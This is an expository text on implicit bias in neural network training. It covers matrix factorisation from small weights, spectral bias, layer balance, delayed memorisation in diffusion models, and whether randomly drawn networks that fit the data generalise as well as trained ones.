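Matrix factorisation shows what small starting weights do when a network has many outputs. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of products of one column and one row that add up to it. In matrix completion, a network is trained on some of a matrix's entries, such as viewers' ratings of films, and has to predict the rest. If the true matrix has low rank, a few entries may be enough to recover it. A two-layer linear network represents the matrix as a product of two weight matrices. If these have large enough dimensions, the architecture allows solutions of any rank, but gradient descent from small starting weights tends to find a low-rank one.

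Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, explain why with a case in which the training data reveal the whole matrix. Let the target be a symmetric matrix whose patterns have strengths μ₁ > μ₂ > … > 0, and let the network compute UUᵀ, with every pattern starting at strength α. The strength σᵢ of pattern i then follows

dσᵢ/dt = 2σᵢ(μᵢ − σᵢ).

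While σᵢ is small, it grows like e^(2μᵢt), so stronger patterns grow faster. Each pattern appears quite suddenly, at a time of about log(1/α)/(2μᵢ). Suppose the patterns have strengths 2 and 1, and α = 10⁻⁶. The stronger pattern appears at about time 3.5 and the weaker one at about 6.9. At time 5 the network has learned strengths of 1.99 and 0.02, so its matrix is almost exactly rank 1. With α = 0.1, the network learns the two patterns at overlapping times, and at time 1 the learned strengths are 1.48 and 0.45.

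The network reaches the same answer in both cases if it trains on the whole matrix. If entries are missing, the order of learning can decide the answer, because training may fit the known entries before it uses any more patterns. Li and colleagues give theoretical and experimental evidence that, as the starting weights shrink to zero, gradient flow generally matches a greedy procedure. The procedure fits the data as well as it can with rank 1 and stops if that is enough. Otherwise, it adds a small amount of the pattern that lowers the loss fastest and repeats this with rank 2, and so on. They also show that the starting weights need not be nearly as small in deeper factorisations, which makes the effect more likely in practice.

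Later work made this more rigorous. *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026) credits Jin and colleagues with a 2023 proof for matrix sensing, in which each training example is a weighted sum of the unknown matrix's entries. Their proof follows gradient descent through every rank up to the target's. *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) derives an exact formula for training in an overparametrised factorisation. Its proof assumes that the starting matrix has full rank, and extending it to small random weights requires a further bound on how close that matrix can come to losing rank.

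### A preference that no norm describes

Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that gradient flow from very small weights finds the fitting matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. If so, matrix factorisation would be another case of a minimum-norm solution. Li and colleagues constructed a counterexample, and Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, proved that explanations based on other norms can also fail.

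The paper's example is a 2 × 2 matrix whose top-left entry is missing. The two entries next to it are both 1, and the bottom-right entry is 0. Keeping any norm of the solution small requires keeping the missing entry bounded, and the nuclear norm is smallest when that entry is 0. Every exact solution has rank 2, because its determinant (top-left times bottom-right, minus the product of the other two) is −1. But changing the bottom-right entry to 0.01 and setting the top-left to 100 gives a matrix with determinant 0, and so rank 1, with an error of only 0.01 in one known entry. For rank-1 matrices that keep the two 1s, this error is the reciprocal of the top-left entry, so it approaches zero as that entry grows.

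If the layers start balanced, as they approximately do with standard small random weights, gradient flow cannot change the sign of the determinant here. A determinant that starts positive therefore stays positive, so the top-left entry times the bottom-right entry stays larger than the product of the other two. As the network fits the data, that product tends to 1 and the bottom-right entry tends to 0, so the missing top-left entry must grow without limit. Every norm of the matrix then goes to infinity, while the matrix approaches rank 1.

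For the usual random starting weights, the determinant is positive with probability one half, and shrinking the weights doesn't change its sign, so chance determines before training whether the theorem applies. If the bottom-right entry is a small number ε instead of 0, the missing entry can stop growing, but only once it is of the order of 1/ε. The example is strong evidence against the idea that a single norm could describe which solutions gradient descent reaches. Rank describes them better here, and Razin and Cohen also found a tendency towards low rank in experiments on tensors. These are tables with more than two dimensions, and they correspond to a certain type of nonlinear network.

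### Balance between layers

One layer can start with much larger weights than another, so a single number cannot describe the starting scale. In the product network, wᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. Under gradient flow, uᵢ² and vᵢ² change at the same rate, so their difference stays constant. If both u weights and both v weights start at 0.1, the network at first computes 0.01x₁ + 0.01x₂, and training on the example ends at about (0.16, 2.42), close to the sparsest fit. If the u weights start at 5 and the v weights at 0.002, the network computes the same function at first, but training ends at about (1.00, 2.00), the solution of the plain linear model.

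Imbalance can therefore make training lazy even when the starting function is close to zero. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) derives how scale and balance combine in networks of this kind, and finds that balanced initial weights give the lowest error when the target uses few inputs. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) gives exact solutions for two-layer linear networks with many outputs, across the whole range from lazy to rich. These solutions require uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, a hidden layer no wider than the task needs, and an imbalance that is the same in every direction. Common random initialisation approximates this last condition in very wide networks.

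With ReLUs, it also matters which layer starts larger. A layer's gradient is proportional to the weights of the other layers, so small early weights and large later ones make the early layer learn faster. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) calls this an upstream initialisation. Kunin and colleagues found that in linear networks, features change rapidly only from a balanced start. In two-layer ReLU networks trained to imitate a smaller network, an upstream start with a small overall scale gave the lowest error on new data, and the hidden units lined up closely with the smaller network's. The reverse imbalance produced no such alignment. The paper also reports that upstream starts reduced the amount of data needed to learn hierarchically structured examples and shortened the delay before networks generalised on modular arithmetic.

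### ReLU networks with very small starting weights

Small starting weights do not guarantee the minimum-norm solution in a ReLU network, even in the favourable case where all the training inputs are at right angles to one another. Boursier and colleagues' 2022 proof that training reaches this solution in that case also requires one neuron that starts out active on every example with a positive label and another that starts out active on every example with a negative label. A random neuron is active on each example with probability one half, so with n examples a network needs something like 2ⁿ neurons, or about 2 × 10¹⁹ for 64 examples, before it is likely to contain both.

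In *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026) worked out how training proceeds in networks of more realistic width. In the limit where the starting weights go to zero, the training loss stays flat for long periods and then drops abruptly. At each drop, one neuron grows from almost nothing and fits all the still-unfitted examples that activate it and whose labels match its sign. In an experiment with six neurons and 64 examples, the drops came at the predicted times.

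Each new neuron fits about half of the remaining examples of its sign, so the network uses several neurons, with a larger total of squared weights, to fit examples that a single neuron could fit. Suppose all 64 labels are +1. One neuron could fit them with half the sum of squared weights equal to √64, or 8. If successive neurons fit 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 examples, the total is √32 + √16 + … + 1 + 1, or about 17.9. For labels of size 1, Town and colleagues proved that with high probability this total is at most five times the minimum when there are many examples of each sign, provided the number of neurons is not exponentially large. The network therefore still ends with small weights, though not the smallest possible.

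The final network can be calculated from the data and the initial weights without any training. Whether each neuron is initially active on each example determines which neurons grow, in what order and to what size. This is a strong form of the third position, but the calculation depends on the dynamics of gradient flow and assumes orthogonal inputs, which are rare in real data.

### Starting scale in transformers

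*An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization* (Yao, Zhang and Xu, 2025) tested the effect of the scale of the initial weights on a small transformer with two layers and one attention head. Each input was a sequence of nine whole numbers. Two adjacent numbers, the anchors, determined how the number just before them was used. When the anchors were from 11 to 20, the answer was the sum of the three numbers, so 50 followed by 12 and 15 gave 77. When they were from 1 to 10, the answer was a random number, fixed for each combination, which the network could only memorise. The dataset had 200,000 sequences, and the additions with anchors 11 and 13, in either order, served as a test.

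Yao and colleagues drew the starting weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation d^(−γ), where d is the number of outputs of the weight matrix. The common default is γ = 0.5, and a larger γ means smaller weights. They tried γ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, which for d = 100 give standard deviations of about 0.25, 0.1 and 0.025. The architecture, the data and the optimiser (AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay) were the same in each case. With γ = 0.3, the training losses on the addition and memorisation tasks fell at nearly the same rate, and the test loss on addition hardly changed, so the network had apparently memorised the sums as well. With γ = 0.8, both the training and test losses on addition fell much faster than the loss on the memorisation task.

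Yao and colleagues trace the difference to the embeddings, the lists of numbers the network uses to represent tokens. When all the weights are small, the early change in a token's embedding depends on the distribution of correct answers in sequences that contain it. Sums with the anchor 20 tend to be larger than sums with the anchor 11, so their embeddings soon move apart. The random answers have almost the same distribution for every memory anchor, so those embeddings stay alike and the network is slow to distinguish them.

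This explanation suggests that "reasoning" is too broad a name for what small weights favour. If the task were addition modulo a fixed number, with every remainder equally common, each anchor would have the same distribution of answers, and the early advantage should disappear. Yao and colleagues also trained GPT-2, an early language model, from small weights on a mixture of logic questions with worked answers and simple children's stories. The loss fell much faster on the logic questions. That fits their account, but the two kinds of text differ in many ways besides reasoning, and formulaic text is easier to predict anyway. The anchor experiment is better evidence because it changes only the scale of the starting weights, though it tests only one pair of anchors.

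## Spectral bias: why smooth patterns are learned first

Matrix factorisation from small starting weights learns the strongest patterns in its data before the weaker ones. Networks that fit a curve often learn in a similar order, with the broad trend early and the rapid wiggles late. This tendency is called spectral bias, or the frequency principle. In the lazy regime, a short calculation explains it, and the architecture, initial weights and optimiser each enter at a different point.

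### Frequency and the original experiments

Most functions can be written as a sum of waves. The wave sin(2πkz) has frequency k, meaning it completes k cycles as z goes from 0 to 1. A smooth function consists mostly of low-frequency waves, and their amplitudes shrink quickly as k grows, as Belis, Bowles and colleagues explain in *Spectral methods* (2026).

Spectral bias concerns response frequency, which is how quickly a network's output changes as its whole input changes. For a network that classifies images, this is different from image frequency, which is how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next. A classifier that gives the same label to slightly altered copies of a photograph has a low response frequency near that photograph, even if the photograph is full of sharp edges.

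In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network on 200 evenly spaced points from a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10, ..., 50. The network fitted the low-frequency waves first, even when the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest, so that the high-frequency waves accounted for most of the loss. Every training step used the full dataset, which rules out batch noise as the cause.

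Rahaman and colleagues then nudged the trained weights in random directions and found that this damaged the fast waves much more easily than the slow ones. They concluded that the weights that produce fast waves fill only a small volume of the weight space. This agrees with Valle Pérez and colleagues' finding that networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions.

A full frequency analysis is impractical for images, because the number of possible frequencies grows exponentially with the number of pixels. In *Frequency Principle*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) instead measured frequency only along the direction in which the images vary most. They also averaged the outputs over similar images to get a smooth part, and treated the remainder as the high-frequency part. The error in the smooth part fell much faster than the error in the high-frequency part for a fully connected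 network on handwritten digits, and for a small convolutional network and the much larger VGG16 on CIFAR-10. Rahaman and colleagues had devised a test that adds noise of a chosen frequency to the labels, and *Spectral Bias in Practice* (2021) extended it to modern CIFAR-10 models. These models most readily learned functions of the low image frequencies common in natural images.

### Why the order arises

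Let K be the matrix of neural tangent kernel values for all pairs of training examples, and let e be the list of errors, each a prediction minus its target. With squared error and infinitesimally small steps, the errors follow

de/dt = −Ke.

An eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors across the training examples that K rescales without changing its shape. The factor by which K rescales it is the eigenvalue λ. In the lazy regime K stays constant, so each pattern shrinks independently of the others. If ê is the amount of one pattern in the errors, then

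ê(t) = ê(0) exp(−λt).

A pattern with eigenvalue 1 falls to 1% of its initial size after about 4.6 units of time, while a pattern with eigenvalue 0.01 takes about 460. Larger steps cannot remove this difference, because the step size cannot exceed 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. Just below that limit, the slow pattern shrinks by only 2% per step and needs about 230 steps to reach 1%.

The running example has only one training input, so it can't show which patterns are learned first. Suppose we add a second input, (2, 1), with target 1. The kernel matrix then has 5 on the diagonal and 4 elsewhere. Its eigenvector (1, 1), which represents equal errors on both examples, has eigenvalue 9, while (1, −1), which represents opposite errors, has eigenvalue 1. Starting from zero weights, the model has to learn an average of 3 and a deviation of 2 on either side. At time 0.5 it predicts 3.75 and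 2.18. The average is almost right, but about 60% of the deviation is still missing, so the second prediction is more than double its target.

With more inputs, the same effect produces spectral bias. A step on one example also moves the outputs for similar inputs, so steps reinforce one another when those outputs need similar corrections and partly cancel when the corrections alternate in sign. Smooth patterns therefore tend to have large eigenvalues. Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay (2026) note in *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* that the eigenvectors are waves when inputs are spread evenly in a few dimensions. In that case, "slow waves first" is an exact description.

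The architecture, initial weights and training inputs determine K, and therefore its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. Under gradient descent, the eigenvalues set how fast each error pattern shrinks. Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, derive how these rates change with other optimisers. The Gauss-Newton method rescales the gradient to cancel the eigenvalues, so all patterns shrink at the same rate, except those with eigenvalues below a numerical cut-off, which it does not learn. The Levenberg-Marquardt method adds a constant μ to the rescaling, so a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks at rate λ/(μ + λ). The table gives the time each method needs to reduce an error pattern to 1%, with μ = 0.01.

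| Optimiser | Rate | Time for λ = 1 | Time for λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | λ | 4.6 | 460 |
| Levenberg-Marquardt | λ/(0.01 + λ) | 4.7 | 9.2 |
| Gauss-Newton | 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The network, its initial weights and the data are the same in every row, so spectral bias cannot be a property of the architecture alone. It does not come from gradient descent alone either, because gradient descent favours patterns with large eigenvalues, whether or not those patterns are smooth.

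### An order of learning and a preference among solutions

If training continues until the training errors reach zero, the network has learned every pattern in its training data, whatever the order. Its predictions for other inputs depend on the final weights. In the lazy regime, all three methods in the table move the weights only along linear combinations of the gradients ∇f(xᵢ) at the training inputs. The Pythagoras argument for least squares therefore applies to each method, so if they start from the same weights and fit the data exactly, they reach the same function, even though they learn the patterns in very different orders.

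That solution still tends to be smooth because lazy training minimises the kernel-dependent distance. If the initial function is zero, the squared distance is the sum of c²/λ over all patterns, where c is the amount of each pattern in the function and λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. These patterns and eigenvalues are those of the kernel over all possible inputs, not just the training inputs. A pattern with eigenvalue 0.01 adds 100 times as much to the squared distance as an equally large one with eigenvalue 1. The kernel thus produces both the order in which patterns are learned and the preference for smooth solutions, which may be why people often treat them as the same thing.

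Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this preference on a problem from physics. In *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I*, they trained small networks to reconstruct functions from conformal field theory, which describes, among other things, magnets at a critical temperature. The training loss enforced a symmetry relating the function's values at z and 1 − z, as well as the function's value at a single point. The form of the network fixed how the function behaves near zero. Infinitely many functions meet these conditions, but the networks came within a few per cent of the physically correct one in a wide range of theories. The method works only because the correct functions are unusually smooth. Polynomials with their high-order terms suppressed also fitted well, but Ghosh and colleagues had to set the strength of the suppression themselves.

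The same bias hurts generalisation when the target varies rapidly. The parity function multiplies inputs that are each +1 or −1, so changing any one input flips the output. Xu and colleagues trained a network on 200 of the 1,024 possible input combinations for a ten-input parity function, and it generalised badly. A small sample of a rapidly varying function can appear to contain slow waves, an effect called aliasing in signal processing. Xu and colleagues argue that the network fits these spurious slow waves first.

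Early stopping favours smooth patterns because the network learns them first. By time T, the network has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−λT) of a pattern with eigenvalue λ. At T = 10, that is practically all of a pattern with eigenvalue 1 and about 10% of one with eigenvalue 0.01. Early stopping therefore trades some fit for smoothness, rather than choosing among solutions that fit the data exactly. An explicit penalty on large weights has much the same effect, and a longer training time corresponds to a weaker penalty.

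Stopping training early helps if the patterns the network learns slowly are mostly noise. Rahaman and colleagues added waves of different frequencies to the labels of handwritten digits and measured the error against the true labels. When the added wave had a high frequency, the error dipped early in training and then rose as the network began to fit the wave. The lowest error hardly depended on how strong the wave was. When the added wave had a low frequency, the network fitted it straight away, so stopping early could not avoid the error it caused.

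### What changes the order

Part of the bias comes from the activation function. Xu and colleagues proved that in a network with one hidden layer of tanh units and small weights, the error at a lower frequency almost always has a larger gradient with respect to every weight than the error at a higher frequency. The exceptions become exponentially rare as the weights shrink. The proof relies on the smoothness of tanh. Ghosh and colleagues found that ReLU networks gave less smooth functions and less accurate reconstructions than networks with tanh or GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU.

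The form of the input also affects which frequencies a network learns easily. Ainslie and colleagues cite earlier work showing that giving a network sines and cosines of its input, instead of the raw numbers, shifts the leading eigenvectors to higher frequencies. Rahaman and colleagues instead placed the inputs along a flower-shaped curve in the plane. The network learned fast waves along the curve more easily when the flower had more petals, because a function that varies slowly across the plane can vary rapidly along a winding path through it.

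The distribution of the training data can by itself make a model learn some patterns before others. Ainslie and colleagues trained models to solve the Poisson equation, which can be used, for example, to predict the shape of a stretched string from the load on it. In a linear model trained by gradient descent, the error for wave k shrinks as exp(−σₖ²t), where σₖ² is the variance of that wave in the training loads. If the variance falls as 1/k⁴, the tenth wave takes 10,000 times as long to learn as the first. If all waves have the same variance, the model learns them at the same speed.

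Ainslie and colleagues also found that measuring error relative to the target can mislead. In their fully connected nonlinear networks, the remaining error was about the same size at every frequency above the lowest. The correct solutions contain little of the fast waves, so this relative error grew with frequency even though the networks did not learn those waves more slowly. Some reports of spectral bias may therefore reflect the target more than how the networks learn. The sine-wave experiment with rising heights avoids this problem because its fast waves were the largest part of the target.

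Common optimisers lie between gradient descent and Gauss-Newton. Adam gives each weight its own step size, which changes the kernel that determines how the errors change during training. The simplified version of Muon that Dragutinović and colleagues studied learns all the singular directions of a linear network at the same speed.

The exponential formula does not hold in the rich regime, where Jiang and colleagues describe convergence as largely an open question. The early experiments used ordinary networks with no special scaling to make them lazy, so the order seems to hold beyond the conditions assumed in its derivation. In the rich regime, an optimiser that weakens the order may also change the solution. When Jiang and colleagues trained networks with enlarged starting weights on handwritten digits, Levenberg-Marquardt shortened the delay between fitting the training data and generalising,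 but its final accuracy on new digits was lower than Adam's. Their experiments indicate that switching to a first-order method after the lazy phase can recover the lost accuracy.

### Delayed memorisation in diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. To train one, developers add noise to real images and have a network predict the noise. For a finite training set, there is a formula for the function that minimises the prediction error. A model that computed this function exactly would only reproduce its training images, so a diffusion model must fit its training data imperfectly to generate new ones.

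Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured when diffusion models begin to copy their training images. They trained U-Nets, a type of convolutional network, on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. With 4 million weights, image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the number of training images. Copying began after roughly 300 steps per training image, which implies about 300,000 steps for 1,024 images and 2.5 million for 8,192. With fewer than about 330 images, the model would start copying before image quality stopped improving.

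Larger training sets delay memorisation even when each image is used just as often as in a smaller set. Bonnaire and colleagues tested this by using the whole training set at every step, and the delay still grew in proportion to the size of the set. Doubling the network's width roughly halved the time taken to reach each of the two stages. These experiments used SGD and networks of 1 million to 16 million weights. With Adam, which most developers use, the same two stages appeared on synthetic data after far fewer steps.

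In *First Learn, Then Memorize*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) trace the delay to the kernel. They proved that, in the lazy regime, training on each image many times with different noise splits the relevant eigenvalues into two groups. Patterns that describe features of the whole dataset have large eigenvalues that grow in proportion to the number of images, n, whereas patterns that distinguish noisy copies of the same image have small eigenvalues that do not grow with n. The loss is an average over the images, so the time needed to learn a pattern is proportional to n divided by its eigenvalue. This time is therefore constant for the dataset's general features and proportional to n for the details of individual images, which matches the two times that Bonnaire and colleagues measured.

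Urfin and colleagues also found the split in a U-Net trained on 256 faces, well outside the lazy regime, and it persisted while the share of memorised images rose from zero to 86%. They then trained the network with a penalty designed to suppress the patterns in the second group. After 10,000 steps, none of the generated images were memorised, compared with about half without the penalty, and the loss on new images was no worse. This is good evidence that those patterns cause the memorisation, at least in a small model. One detail does not match the theory, which predicts that the first group contains one eigenvalue for each pixel. On the face images, it contained about as many eigenvalues as there were images.

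In these models, the order of learning protects against copying only because training stops in time. A network large enough to represent the exact minimiser will memorise if training continues. If the network is too small relative to its training set, its architecture prevents memorisation however long it trains. Bonnaire and colleagues cite studies in which large image generators, including Stable Diffusion, reproduced some of their training images, so neither safeguard is complete.

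### The frequencies in generated images

*An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (Wang and Pehlevan, 2025) examines how image frequency, which Xu and colleagues had set aside, relates to the order in which a diffusion model learns the contents of an image. It solves the training dynamics for a model whose network is linear. The time the model takes to reproduce a pattern is roughly inversely proportional to the pattern's variance in the training set, so a pattern with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long. In natural images, the power at frequency f falls roughly as 1/f², so a detail at twice the frequency would take about four times as long to learn. Wang and Pehlevan suggest that this could explain why generated images often have faults in fine details such as finger joints and the strokes of letters.

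The architecture can disrupt this order. A deep fully connected network followed the inverse-variance rule, but convolutional U-Nets learned many patterns almost at once. Wang and Pehlevan attribute the difference to the small size of the U-Nets' filters. Filters that cover only a small patch change which patterns the network learns together, while using the same weights at every position only speeds up learning.

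*Balancing Frequencies and Pixels in Flow Matching* (Degeorge, Couairon and colleagues, 2026) compares the frequencies in generated and real photographs. In flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion, the network learns a path from noise to images. With the usual loss, which measures errors pixel by pixel, the generated images had about 20% too much power at low and middle frequencies and nearly 60% too little at the highest. By the end of training, the low-frequency excess had gone, but some of the high-frequency shortage remained.

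Slow waves are also the strongest in photographs, so the pixel loss gives them the most weight at first. Degeorge and colleagues therefore tried a loss that weights errors more evenly across frequencies. With this loss, textures such as thatch and knitting appeared much earlier in training, and early errors were smaller at both low and high frequencies. The pixel loss did better later, perhaps because it is more sensitive to the exact position of edges. Starting with the frequency loss and gradually switching to the pixel loss gave the smallest errors in both frequency ranges. At least part of the order in which image generators learn patterns thus comes from the loss that developers choose rather than from an implicit bias.

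Degeorge and colleagues suggest that learning low frequencies first permanently damages a model's ability to generate high ones. Their measurements do not establish this, because the pixel loss gives little weight to fine detail throughout training, which could also explain why the model's outputs still contain too little of it.

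## Would randomly drawn networks that fit the data generalise as well?

The first two positions imply different results for guess and check, which draws random weights until they fit the training data. Networks found this way should generalise about as well as trained ones if good generalisation comes mainly from the architecture, and much worse if it comes mainly from the optimiser. Mingard and colleagues' comparison relied on an infinite-width approximation, so it could not settle the question for networks of ordinary size. Later work has compared random and trained networks directly, or proved results for simplified cases.

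### Experiments with up to 32 images

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, reported that guess and check, which draws random weights until the network fits the training data, reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 weights, and drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The training sets had 2 to 32 images from two classes of handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 photographs. A network of this size can fit its training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, but most of the random networks that fitted them did far better.

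Chiang and colleagues first divided out the size of each layer's weights, then compared only networks with similar training loss. They acknowledge that SGD would otherwise do much better, because most of the networks found by guess and check have a higher loss by this measure. But a low loss after this rescaling roughly indicates a wide margin, and the first position holds that gradient descent favours wide margins. Comparing only networks with similar losses therefore removes part of the effect in dispute.

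Peleg and Hein found that the comparison between SGD and random draws also depends on SGD's starting weights. They collected 2,000 LeNets per method that all fitted the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When SGD started from weights between −1 and 1, its average test accuracy was 83.6%, against 82.8% for random draws. When SGD started from weights scaled in the standard way to the number of inputs in each layer, its average rose to 96.3%. The same scaling did not improve random draws, because rescaling a layer in a ReLU network without bias terms changes the size of the outputs but not the predicted labels.

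Weights between −1 and 1 are large for this network and produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradient are already close to zero once SGD has classified every training image correctly. SGD in effect stopped at that point, before it could widen the margin. The tie that seemed to make the optimiser unnecessary was largely due to the initial weights.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from random networks that already fitted the images, and it improved the test accuracy of almost all of them. On these tasks, the networks that generalise best occupy only a small part of the space of fitting weights. Still, the random networks' 82.8% accuracy is far above the 50% expected from guessing, so the architecture accounts for most of the improvement over chance here. Well-initialised SGD adds another 13.5 percentage points.

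### Why width helped only SGD

Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison at several widths with LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet. SGD became more accurate as the networks grew wider, while the accuracy of random draws hardly changed. The probability that a random network fits the training images also stayed about the same. This agrees with Valle Pérez and colleagues' argument that, beyond a certain size, extra weights barely alter the prior over functions, from which guess and check draws.

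Unlike random sampling, SGD continues to widen the margin after it has fitted the data. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, the margins SGD reached grew strongly with network width, whereas those of random networks grew only slightly. Even the narrowest network generalised well when SGD trained it on 400 images, so good weights existed, but SGD did not find them when it had only a few images to train on.

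Chiang and colleagues reported that width helps random networks too. They adjusted the loss for the size of the weights, but weight size is a poor guide to the margin when networks differ in width. Peleg and Hein instead divided each output by an estimate of how fast it can change with the input. With that adjustment, random networks with similar losses became less accurate as width increased. Because the choice of adjustment can reverse the result, Peleg and Hein based their main conclusions on average accuracy, which needs no adjustment.

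### Two theorems about width and depth

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved how guess and check behaves in matrix factorisation. The training data are n measurements yᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, W*⟩, each a weighted sum of the entries of the true matrix W*, which has low rank. With width k and depth d, the network computes

W = W_d σ(W_{d−1} ⋯ σ(W₁)),

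where σ is the activation function. Guess and check accepts the first random weights whose training loss L_train is below a fixed threshold ε_train. The generalisation loss L_gen measures errors on measurements at right angles to all the training measurements, so the training data do not determine their answers directly.

The theorem on width requires an activation function with σ(−a) = −σ(a), such as tanh or no activation at all. The weights must be independent draws from a symmetric distribution with finite moments and some probability near zero, scaled to the size of each layer. As k grows without limit and everything else stays fixed,

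P(L_gen < ε_gen | L_train < ε_train) − P(L_gen < ε_gen) → 0,

where ε_gen is any chosen level of error. Fitting the training data therefore makes good generalisation no more likely than drawing one set of weights and ignoring the data. For Gaussian weights, the difference is at most of order 1/√k.

In the running example with standard normal weights, fitting the data provided no information about 2w₁ − w₂, the part of the solution that the data leave open. The same happens in a very wide factorisation, where each entry of W is the sum of contributions from many hidden units and the entries behave like independent normal numbers. Measurements at right angles to the training data are then independent of it, so a random draw that fits the data predicts them no better than one that doesn't.

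Gradient descent can do better in the same setting. Alexander and colleagues cite a theorem by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues on two-layer linear factorisations. It shows that gradient descent from very small random weights approximately recovers a low-rank matrix with high probability, if the measurements roughly preserve the size of low-rank matrices. Together, the two theorems give what Alexander and colleagues believe is the first proven case in which gradient descent generalises better than guess and check. Small starting weights also contribute to this advantage, since the order of learning that favours low rank depends on them.

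Depth has the opposite effect. For the second theorem, the network has no activation function, the true matrix has rank 1 and length 1 (the root of the sum of its squared entries), and the weights are Gaussian but rescaled so that their product also has length 1. For some δ between 0 and 1, the measurements must satisfy

(1 − δ)‖M‖² ≤ Σᵢ⟨Aᵢ, M⟩² ≤ (1 + δ)‖M‖²

for every matrix M of rank 2 or less. Then there is a constant c, which depends only on δ, such that

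1 − P(L_gen < c ε_train | L_train < ε_train) = O(1/d).

So in a deep enough network, almost every random draw that fits the training data closely also generalises well.

A random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and multiplying many such matrices compounds the differences. If each layer weakened the second-strongest direction by 30% relative to the strongest, only about 3% of its relative strength would remain after ten layers. A deep random product is therefore nearly rank 1. The difference between two rank-1 matrices has rank at most 2, so by the condition on the measurements, two such matrices can agree on the training data only if they are almost identical. Since the true matrix has rank 1, a nearly rank-1 matrix that fits the data must be close to it.

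This result depends on a close match between the target and the prior. It does not cover targets of higher rank, and there is no reason to expect deeper random networks to suit handwritten digits in the same way. Peleg and Hein found that randomly drawn networks became less accurate with depth. The width theorem keeps the threshold ε_train fixed as the network grows, so it leaves open whether a stricter threshold at each width would let guess and check generalise well.

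Alexander and colleagues tested both predictions on 5 × 5 matrices of rank 1 with 15 measurements. Randomly drawn networks that fit the data generalised worse as width increased and better as depth increased. The same happened with the leaky ReLU, which neither theorem covers and which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. With the ordinary ReLU, guess and check needed too many draws to be practical.

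### Small networks inside large ones

ReLU networks need a different argument. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a network of width W and depth D whose weights all lie between −M and M, drawn uniformly from the settings that fit n examples to within a tolerance τ. Suppose a smaller network, of width w and depth d, approximates the target to within τ/2. Then, with high probability, the share of new inputs on which the random network is wrong by more than τ is at most of order

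wdWD/n,

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Earlier work by Buzaglo and colleagues required the weights to come from a finite list of values.

The proof builds many copies of the small network inside the large one. In each layer, w units reproduce the small network's calculations, with a little room for error in their weights. The other units have strongly negative biases, so their ReLUs output zero and their outgoing weights can take any value. Only about wW of the W² weights in a layer have to lie near particular values, which leaves a large volume of weight settings that compute nearly the right function. The reasoning behind the bound for guess and check then limits how often a poor function is selected.

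With W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, the large network has about 9 million weights between its hidden layers, but wdWD is only 300,000. Even ignoring constants, the theorem would still require several times as many examples as CIFAR-10 contains. The bound also grows with W, so for a fixed amount of data it gives no guarantee for very wide networks. It is therefore compatible with the width theorem for matrix factorisation, although the two results use different activation functions and priors.

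Madhow and Wang extend the result to data with wrong labels by adding units to the small network to memorise the errors. If a fixed fraction ε of labels is wrong, the guaranteed bound on the error is at best about Wε, where W is the network's width. With 1% wrong labels, this bound reaches 100% for a network 100 units wide. The theorems show that an architecture can generalise without bias from the optimiser when a small network explains the data, but they do not compare the accuracy of randomly drawn networks with that of networks trained by gradient descent.

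*Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) derives another upper bound on how many examples are needed for randomly drawn networks that fit the data to generalise. Tests on linear networks with two, four and six layers, using 1,000 random draws per network, gave results consistent with the bound.

### Counting networks instead of drawing them

Guess and check soon becomes impossible as the training set grows. Labels chosen at random match 32 two-class images about once in 4 billion tries, and 600 ten-class images once in 10⁶⁰⁰. Random networks may do better or worse than this, but not by enough to make large training sets practical. Physicists have a similar problem when counting the arrangements of particles that have a given energy. They estimate the number without listing the arrangements, and researchers have adapted their methods to networks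 by replacing arrangements with weight settings and energy with training error. The logarithm of the volume of weight settings with a given training error is called the entropy.

*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) applied this approach to small networks that had to separate the points of a spiral. Typical networks with zero training error had very high test accuracy, which rose with depth. In the four tasks studied in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), typical networks with low training loss generalised at least as well as networks trained with SGD. The advantage was larger in narrow networks and faded at a width of 1,000.

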